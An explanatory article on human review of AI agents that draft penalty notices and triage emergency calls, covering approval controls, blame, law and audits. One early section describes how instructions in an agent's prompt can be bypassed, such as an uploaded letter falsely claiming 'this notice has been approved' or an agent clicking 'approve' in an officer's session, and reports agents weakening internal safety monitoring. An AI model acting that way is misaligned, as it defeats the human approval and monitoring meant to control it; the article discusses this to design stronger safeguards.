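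The two jobs also need different defaults when approval isn't possible. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action if the approval system fails or the supervisor can't be reached. That is right for penalty notices, because the worst result is usually a late fine. Holding back an ambulance under the same rule could kill someone, so a control room should default to the dispatcher's own priority or, when no dispatcher is free, to the higher-priority response.

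### Why the records system must control who can issue a notice

IMDA warns that safeguards written into an agent's instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends enforcing human approval through the system itself where possible. If an agency instructs its agent never to issue a notice without an officer's approval, the language model processes that rule as text, along with everything else in its input. A later message telling it to "clear the backlog by Friday" may seem to override the rule, and a driver could upload a letter containing the words "this notice has been approved". In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

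The records system can make it impossible for the agent to issue a notice. The agent gets its own account, which can read evidence, create a draft and place it in the queue, but only an officer's account can change a notice's status to "issued". The system also has to tie the approval to the exact version the officer saw, so that if the agent corrects an address afterwards, the notice returns to the queue.

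Giving the agent a separate account doesn't help if it can also use the officer's account. Some agents operate a computer screen, clicking and typing as a person would. If one runs while the officer is logged in, it can press "approve" itself. IMDA's rule of thumb that an agent should have no more authority than the person it works for doesn't prevent this, because the officer is allowed to issue notices. The approval therefore needs something the agent can't supply, such as the officer's touch on a physical security key.

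Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's case studies, uses similar limits for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An enforcement agency could give its agent a credential that only lets it draft bus-lane penalty notices from one week's camera footage, so that a fault could not spread to other offences.

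These controls can prove that an officer approved a notice, but not that she read it. Singapore may eventually also ask for evidence that officers read the notices. Its digital minister told parliament in October 2026 that the government was studying whether high-risk uses of AI need further safeguards, which could include independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. If an outside body planted errors in draft notices, the share that officers caught would be evidence of this kind for the approval step.

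## Who is responsible when an approved decision is wrong

The system records who approved a decision, but that person may have had little chance of preventing a mistake in it. Suppose the draft notice for the blocked exit goes out with all its errors. It names last year's tenant, demands $1,000 for a repeat offence and doesn't mention the waiters who cleared the crates. An officer who was not at the visit approved it in 50 seconds.

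Suppose too that when the husband called to say his wife was "breathing funny", the software suggested a middle priority, the dispatcher accepted it, and the ambulance came too late for his wife, who was in cardiac arrest.

### Who knew what

At least four parties contributed to each mistake: the reviewer, the agency, the vendor that sold the product, and the developer of the AI model inside it. The table adds plausible details to the two invented cases.

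| | Wrong notice | Under-triaged call |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Could have opened the recording and seen the waiters, but had no sign that the tenant had changed | Heard "breathing funny" and could have asked how often the patient took a breath |
| Agency | Knew from complaints that its register was out of date, and expected 70 approvals an hour | Chose a high alert threshold, knowing that it would miss more arrests |
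| Vendor | Saw customers correcting the occupier's name again and again, and could have left the field blank | Had tested the software only on another city's calls, and could have told the agency so |
| Model's developer | Knew that its model writes likely phrases such as "required exit" without evidence, but not that anyone used it for fire notices | Knew that its speech recognition was weaker on some accents, and could have published the figures |

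One way to assign responsibility is to hold whoever could have prevented the error with the least work responsible. An officer might need three minutes to look up the current tenant, or 500 hours for 10,000 notices. The agency could have a programmer connect the register to company records, which might take 40 hours in total. Legal scholars call a party in the agency's position the "cheapest cost avoider", and many argue that it should bear the loss because it then has a reason to fix the problem.

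The omission of the waiters looks more like the officer's fault, since the recording showed them. But at 70 approvals an hour she had about 51 seconds for each notice, and the recording lasts 20 minutes. If she could have taken longer without penalty, much of the responsibility is hers. If that rate was a compulsory target, most of it belongs to whoever set it.

The dispatcher's responsibility also depends on what she was free to do. If her instructions told her to ask about breathing and she didn't, she is responsible for that omission whatever the screen showed. The manager, not the dispatcher, chose the alert threshold. Setting it high means accepting that the software will miss some cardiac arrests, although nobody can know in advance which patients those will be. That may be reasonable, given the problems false alerts cause.

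In practice, it can be hard to find anyone in an agency who will answer for the whole process. In February 2025, a Queensland MP asked the transport minister for the error rates of the state's seatbelt cameras, the share of fines that drivers contested successfully, and the rules that reviewers apply. In his reply, published in the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), the minister gave no figures, said his department no longer held the procedures, and referred the MP to the Treasurer. Yet the department holds the contract with the camera supplier, so it is well placed to demand the error rates.

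### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, whether by accident or by design.

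Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

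Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell on them and largely not on the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. A dispatcher who accepts a wrong priority is in a similar position, because she can't see the threshold, the software's miss rate or the result of any earlier test.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. This case is less clear-cut than Three Mile Island. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, which was within her control, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about safety drivers' known tendency to stop paying attention.

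The reviewer should still carry some responsibility. A driver who receives a wrong notice needs someone with the power to cancel it and a duty to explain it. The earlier model of the officer's incentives also suggests that reviewers check more carefully when they face consequences for missing an error, so an officer who could never be blamed would have less reason to open the recording. And if an agency can blame "the system" for a mistake, its managers may avoid responsibility as well as the officer.

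This reply is compatible with Elish's argument, because she objects to holding people responsible for more than they could control. An agency could name two people for each type of notice. The officer would be responsible for errors she could have caught with the information on her screen and the time she had, and a senior official would be responsible for the workload, the data sources and the settings. Naming the senior official matters more, since that person can prevent the same error in thousands of cases.

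Vendors and model developers are harder to hold to account. Singapore's government holds that its existing principle of human accountability also applies to AI agents, and a minister said in October 2026 that he would welcome AI developers taking responsibility when their models cause harm, CNA reported. His statement carried no penalty for developers that decline. The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell the authorities. An agency that wants error reports from its vendor therefore probably has to require them in the contract.

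### When a human reviewer changes which law applies

Under European and British data protection law, a decision can fall outside the rules on automated decisions if a human reviews it. The rules on high-risk AI in Europe and in the US federal government apply whether or not a human reviews the output. In an Australian case, the lack of human thought meant there was no decision.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far organisations can avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied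 scores and that the bank made the decision.

The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the woman's protection would have a gap. The bank made the decision but couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had made no decision. The driver or the patient could face the same gap between an agency and its vendor.

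The judges did not say how often people must depart from a score to show that they don't draw strongly on it. The Swedish ambulance trial shows why the percentage of departures alone would mislead. Dispatchers usually chose the highest-scoring patient, but often did so even when they couldn't see the score. A court would also need to know how often people reach the same answer without it.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a test of this kind. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act covers public bodies and companies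 that handle personal data, with a parallel version for police work.

The Act sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate. An officer who approves notices in 50 seconds might meet its standard if the photograph is clear and she often rejects drafts, or fail if she never opens the evidence. The agency has a reason to claim that she meets it, since this avoids the extra safeguards. A good way to test the claim would be to put deliberate errors in some drafts and check whether she catches them.

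In one Australian case, a lack of human involvement helped the agency. In 2014, the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest, and he paid. An official had entered some details into the system that generated the letter but had not read it before it went out. The tax office later sought the rest of the interest, saying it had never decided to waive it. In 2018, two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process, as well as some outward expression of that conclusion, and that nobody had reached one here.

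The third judge thought that this definition of a decision had not kept up with technology, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them. His concern also applies to penalty notices, because an agency could use the majority's reasoning to refuse to honour a letter cancelling a fine. A driver could use the same reasoning to challenge a fine that no officer had considered. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. The case concerned a federal tax power, and state fines such as Queensland's depend on state law.

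An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and offer a way to appeal. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees it. The memo does not bind cities, counties or states, so it does not cover the 911 centres in Seattle, Snohomish County or New Orleans.

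### Europe's AI Act is stricter on calls than on fines

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid (European Union, 2024). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

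One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the software in Copenhagen and Seattle, is a program that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify it. The Commission treats this program as high-risk even though the call-taker decides, but not a program that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords. The difference between the two is small, because a highlighted keyword can influence a dispatcher almost as much as an alert. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting one triage system into harmless-looking parts, since the Commission would assess linked parts, including cooperating AI agents, as a whole.

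The Commission's examples for emergency calls do not include an agent on a non-emergency line. There is a good argument for including such an agent, because it sorts emergencies from other calls, but the guidelines do not settle the matter. Whatever the agent's class, the operator would normally have to tell callers that they are talking to an AI. The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

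The bus-lane notice gets much less protection. The Act lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement, including profiling suspects and judging the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. The Commission excludes administrative offences from the high-risk category, along with number-plate readers and software that detects speeding or drivers using phones. Queensland's cameras would therefore probably not be high-risk in Europe. A tool that turns a recording into a police report would probably not be high-risk either, because the Commission excludes transcription and the structuring of information.

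Other police tools come closer to being high-risk. Singapore's Case Recommender compares investigators' findings with each other, and the Commission counts checking evidence for consistency as a way of judging its reliability. A European force using such a tool in criminal investigations might well have to treat it as high-risk. Even if a government calls an offence "administrative", courts may treat it as criminal. The Commission notes that they also consider whether the penalty is meant to punish or deter, as most traffic fines are, and how severe it could be.

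Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It generally must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Seattle did not tell 911 callers about its prompts, which Ryan Calo of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2026) called a serious concern.

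These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for emergency triage on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. An ambulance service that installs triage software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could use it without the oversight duties until August 2030, 32 months after they start for new systems.

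The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In practice, the dispatcher has a stronger claim to proper training than the officer who reviews bus-lane notices.

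| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect of having a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after SCHUFA | Public bodies and companies; a separate directive covers police work on crime | Avoids the rules on automated decisions, unless the decision draws strongly on the AI's output |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Public bodies and companies, with a parallel version for police | Avoids the extra safeguards if the involvement is meaningful |
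| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Does not change the risk class; oversight is compulsory |
| US memo of April 2025 | Federal agencies | Does not stop a system being high-impact |
| Pintarich | Australian federal decision-makers, unless a statute provides otherwise | Without a person's reasoning, there may be no decision |

In Europe, the restaurant has less legal protection than the driver. Data protection law protects only individuals, so a company that receives a wrong notice can't rely on the SCHUFA ruling, and the AI Act's oversight duties probably don't cover its notice either. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law on challenging official decisions.

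### The records needed to assign responsibility

An investigator can't compare what the four parties knew unless somebody kept the evidence. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage", an unbroken record from the source data through the AI's recommendation to the decision and its effects. It would include an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the restaurant notice, the record would begin with the register entry for the old tenant and end with the payment or the challenge.

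The first draft is the most important part of the record because it shows whether the software introduced the chain from another building and the officer missed it, or she added it herself. The edits show whether she corrected other fields, which would suggest that she read at least some of the notice. A record of the evidence on her screen shows whether she could have seen the waiters. The model's version and settings let the agency find other notices with the same fault.

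Time spent is easy to misread on its own, and means more when the record also shows which parts of the recording she played.

A detailed log of the officer's actions could worsen the moral crumple zone, because it would show that she approved the notice in 50 seconds but not that a manager had set a target of 70 an hour. The agency should therefore also record the length of the queue, the target in force, earlier complaints about the register, and who last changed the settings. For the emergency line, the record should include the threshold, who approved it, and the miss rate they expected.

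When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, the software deleted its first draft once an officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Defence lawyers can ask to see drafts that exist, so deleting them spares the agency work. But without the draft, an officer accused of a false statement can't prove that the software wrote it, and a defendant can't prove that the officer ignored a warning sign.

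Draft notices take up too little storage to justify deleting them. If each is 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them need 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. Privacy is a better reason to delete them, because a draft may contain false claims about somebody or details about bystanders. An agency can address this by limiting who may open old drafts.

A California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 524, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.

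Utah's law, SB 180 of 2025, is weaker. It requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated text and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but it does not require police to keep the draft. A Utah officer therefore accepts responsibility for the text even though there may be no record of where an error came from. This is close to the situation Elish describes.

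Neither law requires agencies to record how long the officer spent on the review or the officer's workload at the time. Both concern police reports, so an agency that drafts parking or fire safety notices may have no duty to keep its drafts.

### Do oversight duties protect the public?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials can override the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green found that the policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight required.

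Green's second criticism is that the policies make matters worse. A promise of human oversight reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the result. On this view, a system with a weak reviewer is more dangerous than an openly automated one, because people would scrutinise the automated one more closely.

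The evidence on human performance supports much of the first criticism but is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Physicians trained in using AI still did worse with flawed advice, which casts doubt on how much Article 14's "awareness" of automation bias will achieve. But pathologists who could examine the tissue themselves adopted few of the AI's errors, and the first human reviewers in Queensland discard most of what the AI flags. People seem to oversee AI reasonably well when they have the evidence, enough time and a familiar task.

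His second criticism applies most strongly to laws that reward an agency for having a reviewer. Under British and EU data protection law, an agency that can show real human involvement escapes some duties, so it gains from exaggerating what its officers do. The AI Act and the US memo reduce that incentive, because adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system and the agency has duties besides oversight. But Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't require anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. An ambulance service could meet the training requirement and still have a dispatcher who accepts almost every wrong priority.

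Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the tool. He doesn't propose removing the people, but his approach moves the burden from the officer to the institution. For the restaurant notice, the agency would have to publish a detection rate that covers out-of-date names and missing facts. A poor result would count against the whole arrangement instead of one officer.

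The main drawback of his proposal is delay. If a triage tool does find more cardiac arrests, some patients will die while a council waits for proof, and partly effective oversight may be better than none. An agency also often can't get that proof without using the tool on real calls. A council could approve a tool for a randomised trial like Copenhagen's, with an end date and a commitment to publish, and vote again once it had the results.

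## How errors are found and corrected after approval

After a reviewer approves a wrong penalty notice or call priority, the agency depends on somebody noticing the result. It has five main ways to find these errors, and each misses some.

| Source | What it tends to reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Errors that the recipient can see and prove | Errors in notices that people simply pay |
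| Complaints | Problems that annoy many people | Harm that the person affected doesn't know about |
| Random audits | Common errors, whether or not anyone objects | Rare errors, and facts missing from the file |
| Incident reviews | The causes of one serious failure | Failures that happened to do no harm |
| Hospital outcomes | Serious illness behind a low-priority call | Patients who never reached a hospital |

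### Why a low appeal rate doesn't prove accuracy

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 notices and 1% of them are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly fined people appeals, and all of them win, the agency cancels 10 notices and the other 90 errors stay hidden. Judged by successful appeals, its error rate is only 0.1%. If the agency made appealing harder, so that only one in 50 of these people appealed, the apparent error rate would fall to 0.02% without any change in the notices.

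In Western Australia, at least two people review each image that the AI seatbelt cameras flag before the state issues a fine, according to WA Government's *Safety cameras*. In the first six months, from October 2025, the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines and withdrew about 2,050, as Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. Reece Whitby, the state's road safety minister, defended the cameras by saying that this was less than 4% and that "the vast majority of fines are accurate".

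The table compares those fines with the parking fines that Adelaide's council issued in 2024–25 using AI-equipped camera cars, as reported in techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026).

| | Western Australia, seatbelts | Adelaide, parking |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 53,000 | 31,373 |
| Requests for a review | 3,381 (6.4%) | 2,199 (7.0%) |
| Fines cancelled | 2,050 | 563 |
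| Cancelled, as a share of reviews | about 60% | 26% |
| Cancelled, as a share of all fines | 3.9% | 1.8% |

About 94% of the Western Australian fines were never reviewed, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong. If none were, the overall error rate would be at most 3.9%. It could be lower because not every cancellation was an error. The state waived some fines when a driver had collected several on the same day for the same offence. If the unreviewed fines were wrong as often as the ones drivers appealed, the overall rate would be about 60%. The actual rate is probably much nearer 3.9%, because drivers with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the state would have to re-examine a random sample of uncontested fines to find out.

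Appealing can also cost more than the fine. In Queensland, a driver can ask for a review online, but seatbelt notices don't mention this option, according to Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*. If the review fails, the driver has to appear in court twice, perhaps hundreds of kilometres from home. Prosecutors can bring in engineers from the camera company at a cost of A$8,000 to A$12,000, and a driver who loses may have to pay for them. The fine itself is A$1,251. Counting only the fine and the cheaper engineers, a driver should go to court only if the chance of winning is above:

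8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 1,251) ≈ 86%

Time off work would raise that threshold, and the four demerit points at stake would lower it. An innocent driver with a blurred photograph could easily decide to pay. Brown and Raj point out that the transport department can then cite the high proportion of guilty outcomes as evidence that its cameras are accurate.

### What a cancelled fine means

A court may cancel a fine even when the reviewer read the photograph correctly. In January 2026, a Queensland magistrate heard the case of Hugo Burton, whose passenger had slipped his seatbelt under his arm during the journey. She dismissed the fine because Burton couldn't reasonably keep looking across at his passenger while driving on a motorway (McArthur, 2026, *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*).

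Police in Western Australia have dropped hundreds of seatbelt cases because they had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers weren't wearing seatbelts properly, the motoring website WhichCar reports. By then, the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and drivers had overturned about 5,700, or 7%. The share had nearly doubled since April, but that doesn't show that the AI or its reviewers had become less accurate, because drivers had also found a good legal defence. An opposition politician asked in September how many cases police were abandoning and why, but the minister gave no number (Freeman, *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, 2026). Four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December, despite objections from a seatbelt advocacy group (6PR, *‘Robodebt on wheels’*, 2026).

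Other cases suggest that a reviewer misread the photograph. A court in New South Wales dismissed a A$410 phone fine after the driver's lawyer argued that the images showed he wasn't touching the phone. The account in Cardinal's *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* (2026) comes from that lawyer. In Western Australia, Milly Bartlett says that sunlight made her seatbelt look white in the black-and-white image, so it blended in with her top. Bartlett had been waiting three weeks for the result of her appeal when McArthur reported her case in March.

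The error can also be in the notice itself. In early 2020, hundreds of drivers in Canberra received speeding notices with the wrong date because the automated system had not allowed for the leap year. Only one of them, an engineer named Dennis Levy, went to court. He argued that his car had been parked 50 kilometres away on the date printed on his notice, and he won, according to The Canberra Times' *Speeding challenges likely as court ruling exposes major network systems flaw*. The agency said it had fixed the fault on 13 March, but his case showed that it had not, because the camera photographed his car on 16 March and the notice said 17 March.

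In 2026, another legal problem put about 13,000 Canberra fines in doubt: the formal approval for the city's AI cameras covered phones but didn't mention seatbelts. Courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt fines that drivers contested, but those rulings didn't prove that the approval was sound. The ACT Government's *Road Transport (Safety and Traffic Management) Traffic Offence Detection Device Approval 2026* (2026) now covers seatbelt detection.

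An agency should record why it cancelled each fine. If a photograph was misread, the agency's reviewers were at fault, but a new legal defence or a gap in the approval needs a different remedy.

People who pay promptly often get nothing back. About 6,500 of the Canberra drivers had already paid, so the agency considers their cases settled and is keeping their demerit points in force. In November 2026, South Australian police withdrew 8,383 speeding fines because officers had tested the cameras at the wrong time of day, but they won't refund another 70,184 that drivers had already paid (HeadTopics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million*). Those cameras don't depend on AI, but the case shows how few people a correction may reach, since drivers had already paid 89% of the affected fines.

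The police and the Canberra agency both say the evidence itself was accurate, which is some reason not to refund people who did break the law. But refusing refunds means that two drivers with identical fines are treated differently because one paid sooner. If the photograph was misread, that reason doesn't apply, and the agency should refund everyone affected without waiting for them to ask.

### Queensland's double demerit points

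Queensland's worst known camera error was in how the system applied demerit points, not in the photographs. A driver there who commits a second seatbelt offence within 12 months can get double demerit points. But if the offence is failing to make sure a passenger wears a seatbelt properly, the points double only when the passenger is under 16. Until November 2021, police enforced this rule at the roadside, where they could find out the passenger's age. The camera system applied double points without establishing the passenger's age.

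The transport minister, Bailey (2023), reported in *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* that 1,842 drivers received the wrong points between 1 November 2021 and 31 August 2023. The state wrongly suspended 626 licences; 505 of those drivers had already served their suspensions and 121 were still serving them. Bailey said the offences and fines were correct.

The staff who reviewed the images were only deciding whether an offence had occurred, as Information Age notes, and they got that right. More reviews of the same images would not have revealed the error, because the computer applied the wrong penalty afterwards.

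A simple software test could have revealed the fault earlier. Testers could have entered an invented driver with two offences, the second involving a 30-year-old passenger, and checked whether the system gave four points or eight. The department could also have counted how often drivers received double points for passenger offences detected by camera. Any such case needed an explanation, because the cameras couldn't establish a passenger's age. Barton's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended* reports that a routine analysis of trends exposed the fault only after 22 months.

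The department corrected the software immediately, but correcting the penalties took longer. When Bailey announced the fault on 8 September, he told suspended drivers not to drive. Four days later, the department had contacted or tried to contact all 121 of them but was still developing a procedure to correct their records (Bailey, in *Camera Detected Offence Program*, 2023). An agency whose notices can lead to people losing their licences should have that procedure ready before it issues any notices.

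### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was much simpler than a modern AI agent, looked for fraud among people who claimed unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it made many fraud findings by itself and referred others to an investigator. Michigan later reviewed tens of thousands of decisions that nobody had appealed and found that most were wrong (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

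| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. An agency would have been badly wrong to treat the other 93% as accepted.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages are therefore error rates for accusations of fraud, not for overpayments.

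The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, but the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so the investigators may not account for the whole difference. They also left many errors in place. This may be because the agency had often averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. It had done so in 72% of the reversals in a partial count of these cases from May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

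Suppose a man earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if he earned about $460 every week, including the seven when he claimed to have no work. An investigator who checked the $6,000 with his employer would find it correct. As in Queensland, the error was in the rule, so rechecking the facts of each case didn't help.

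Many accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that this number comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The later figures cover far more cases and are more reliable.

Michigan stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 but took two more years to finish the review. By then it was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017), but some people had already lost wages, tax refunds or their homes. A class action for about 3,000 of them led to a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, and payments were due by the end of March (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Someone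 accused through MiDAS in October 2013 would have waited more than ten years for that compensation.

### Linking emergency calls to outcomes

Patients rarely learn what priority their call received, so an ambulance service has to look for under-triage itself. It can include the call's reference number in the dispatch record and the crew's notes, then use the patient's name, date of birth and time of arrival to find the hospital record.

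This method misses calls that ended without an ambulance, because no crew wrote notes. The service should therefore also work backwards from outcomes. It can list the district's cardiac arrests, strokes, intensive care admissions and sudden deaths, and search for calls from the same address or telephone number in the 48 hours before each one. The search should include the non-emergency line and calls that an AI agent closed. This approach will still miss a patient who recovered at home after a dangerous delay.

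The measure to calculate is:

under-triage rate = seriously ill patients given too low a priority ÷ all seriously ill patients

Dividing by all calls instead would make almost any system look safe, because most callers aren't seriously ill. The service should decide in advance what counts as seriously ill, for example based on the first vital signs the crew recorded. It should also calculate the rate for each language and patient group, as in this invented example.

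| Language of the call | Seriously ill patients | Given too low a priority | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Spanish | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Both | 1,100 | 96 | 8.7% |

Spanish speakers fare twice as badly, which the combined rate doesn't show. With only 100 Spanish-speaking patients, the plausible range for their rate is about 9% to 23%, so the service should keep collecting cases while it looks for a cause. It can first compare the software's suggestion with the dispatcher's final priority in those 16 calls. If the software suggested the right priority and dispatchers lowered it, changing the speech recogniser won't help. The service also needs the same figures from before it installed the software, since Spanish speakers may have fared just as badly then.

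Calls that the software or a dispatcher downgraded or closed need their own review. A random sample of these calls can put an upper limit on the share that were missed emergencies (about 3/n if none are found in a sample of n). Staff should also listen to every such call that preceded a second call, a late ambulance or a death. Someone who knows that the patient died will find the warning signs obvious, so the service should mix these recordings with ordinary ones, hide the outcomes and ask clinicians what priority they would have given each call.

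Hospital records can also show over-triage, for instance when patients who received the fastest response turn out to have minor problems. A cautious system will produce a few such cases, but a sharp increase after a software update would be a reason to check the threshold.

### How to read the override rate

An agency can calculate its override rate from the approval log every day at almost no cost, which makes it a tempting measure of oversight. But it depends on three other rates:

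override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs rejected

The two invented agencies in the next table have the same low override rate for opposite reasons.

| For 10,000 drafts | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 96 | 96 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 4 | 4 |
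| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 12% |
| Wrong notices issued | 24 | 704 |

If each agency re-examined 500 approved notices at random, the first would expect to find about one error and the second about 36. Deliberately planted errors would also reveal the difference between the agencies. In a control room, managers can use the outcomes linked to each call to find calls where the software suggested too low a priority, then count how many of those the dispatchers moved to a higher priority.

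A change in how often reviewers override the software is ambiguous. If the rate halves after an update, the supplier may have fixed half the errors, or reviewers may have started to trust the software too much. Managers should also check a sample of the overrides to see how many were justified.

For notices, an agency should track the error rate among approved notices, the detection rate, the reasons for cancellations and the time it takes to correct a mistake. For emergency calls, it should track under-triage, over-triage, missed emergencies among closed calls, and waiting times after a downgrade. Seattle stopped tracking these waiting times for its nurse line. The agency should also break down each figure by software version, so that managers can see whether an update made things worse.

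### When to suspend a system

An agency should decide before launch what would make it suspend the system, because managers who have come to depend on it will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

When the fault lies in a rule, one confirmed case is enough to act on. If the system has doubled one driver's points because of an adult passenger, it has probably done the same to others. The agency should stop doubling points that day and search its records for everyone affected. It can keep the cameras on if the offences themselves are correct. Canberra's agency did something similar. It paused its seatbelt fines when it found the gap in the approval and resumed them within about two weeks.

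For scattered errors, an agency needs a numerical limit. Suppose it accepts that up to 1% of approved notices will be wrong, and re-examines 300 at random each month. At a 1% error rate, it would expect about three errors, and chance would produce eight or more in only about 1% of months, so eight is a reasonable trigger. If the true error rate rose to 4%, the audit would find at least eight errors in about nine months out of ten. At 2%, it would do so in only about one month in four, so the agency should also add up the results over several months.

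The agency should also stop a system that it can no longer check, for example because the audits have lapsed or the logs no longer show what the AI suggested. Before restarting it, the agency should test the corrected version on the cases that failed and on new ones that the supplier hasn't seen.

A control room can often suspend one function of the software and keep the rest. If it finds that the software has lowered the priority of seriously ill patients, it can block its priority suggestions and leave the cardiac arrest alerts running. Suspending an agent that answers calls is harder, because people have to take over its work at once. A centre that depends on one needs enough trained staff it can call in, or callers will be left on hold.
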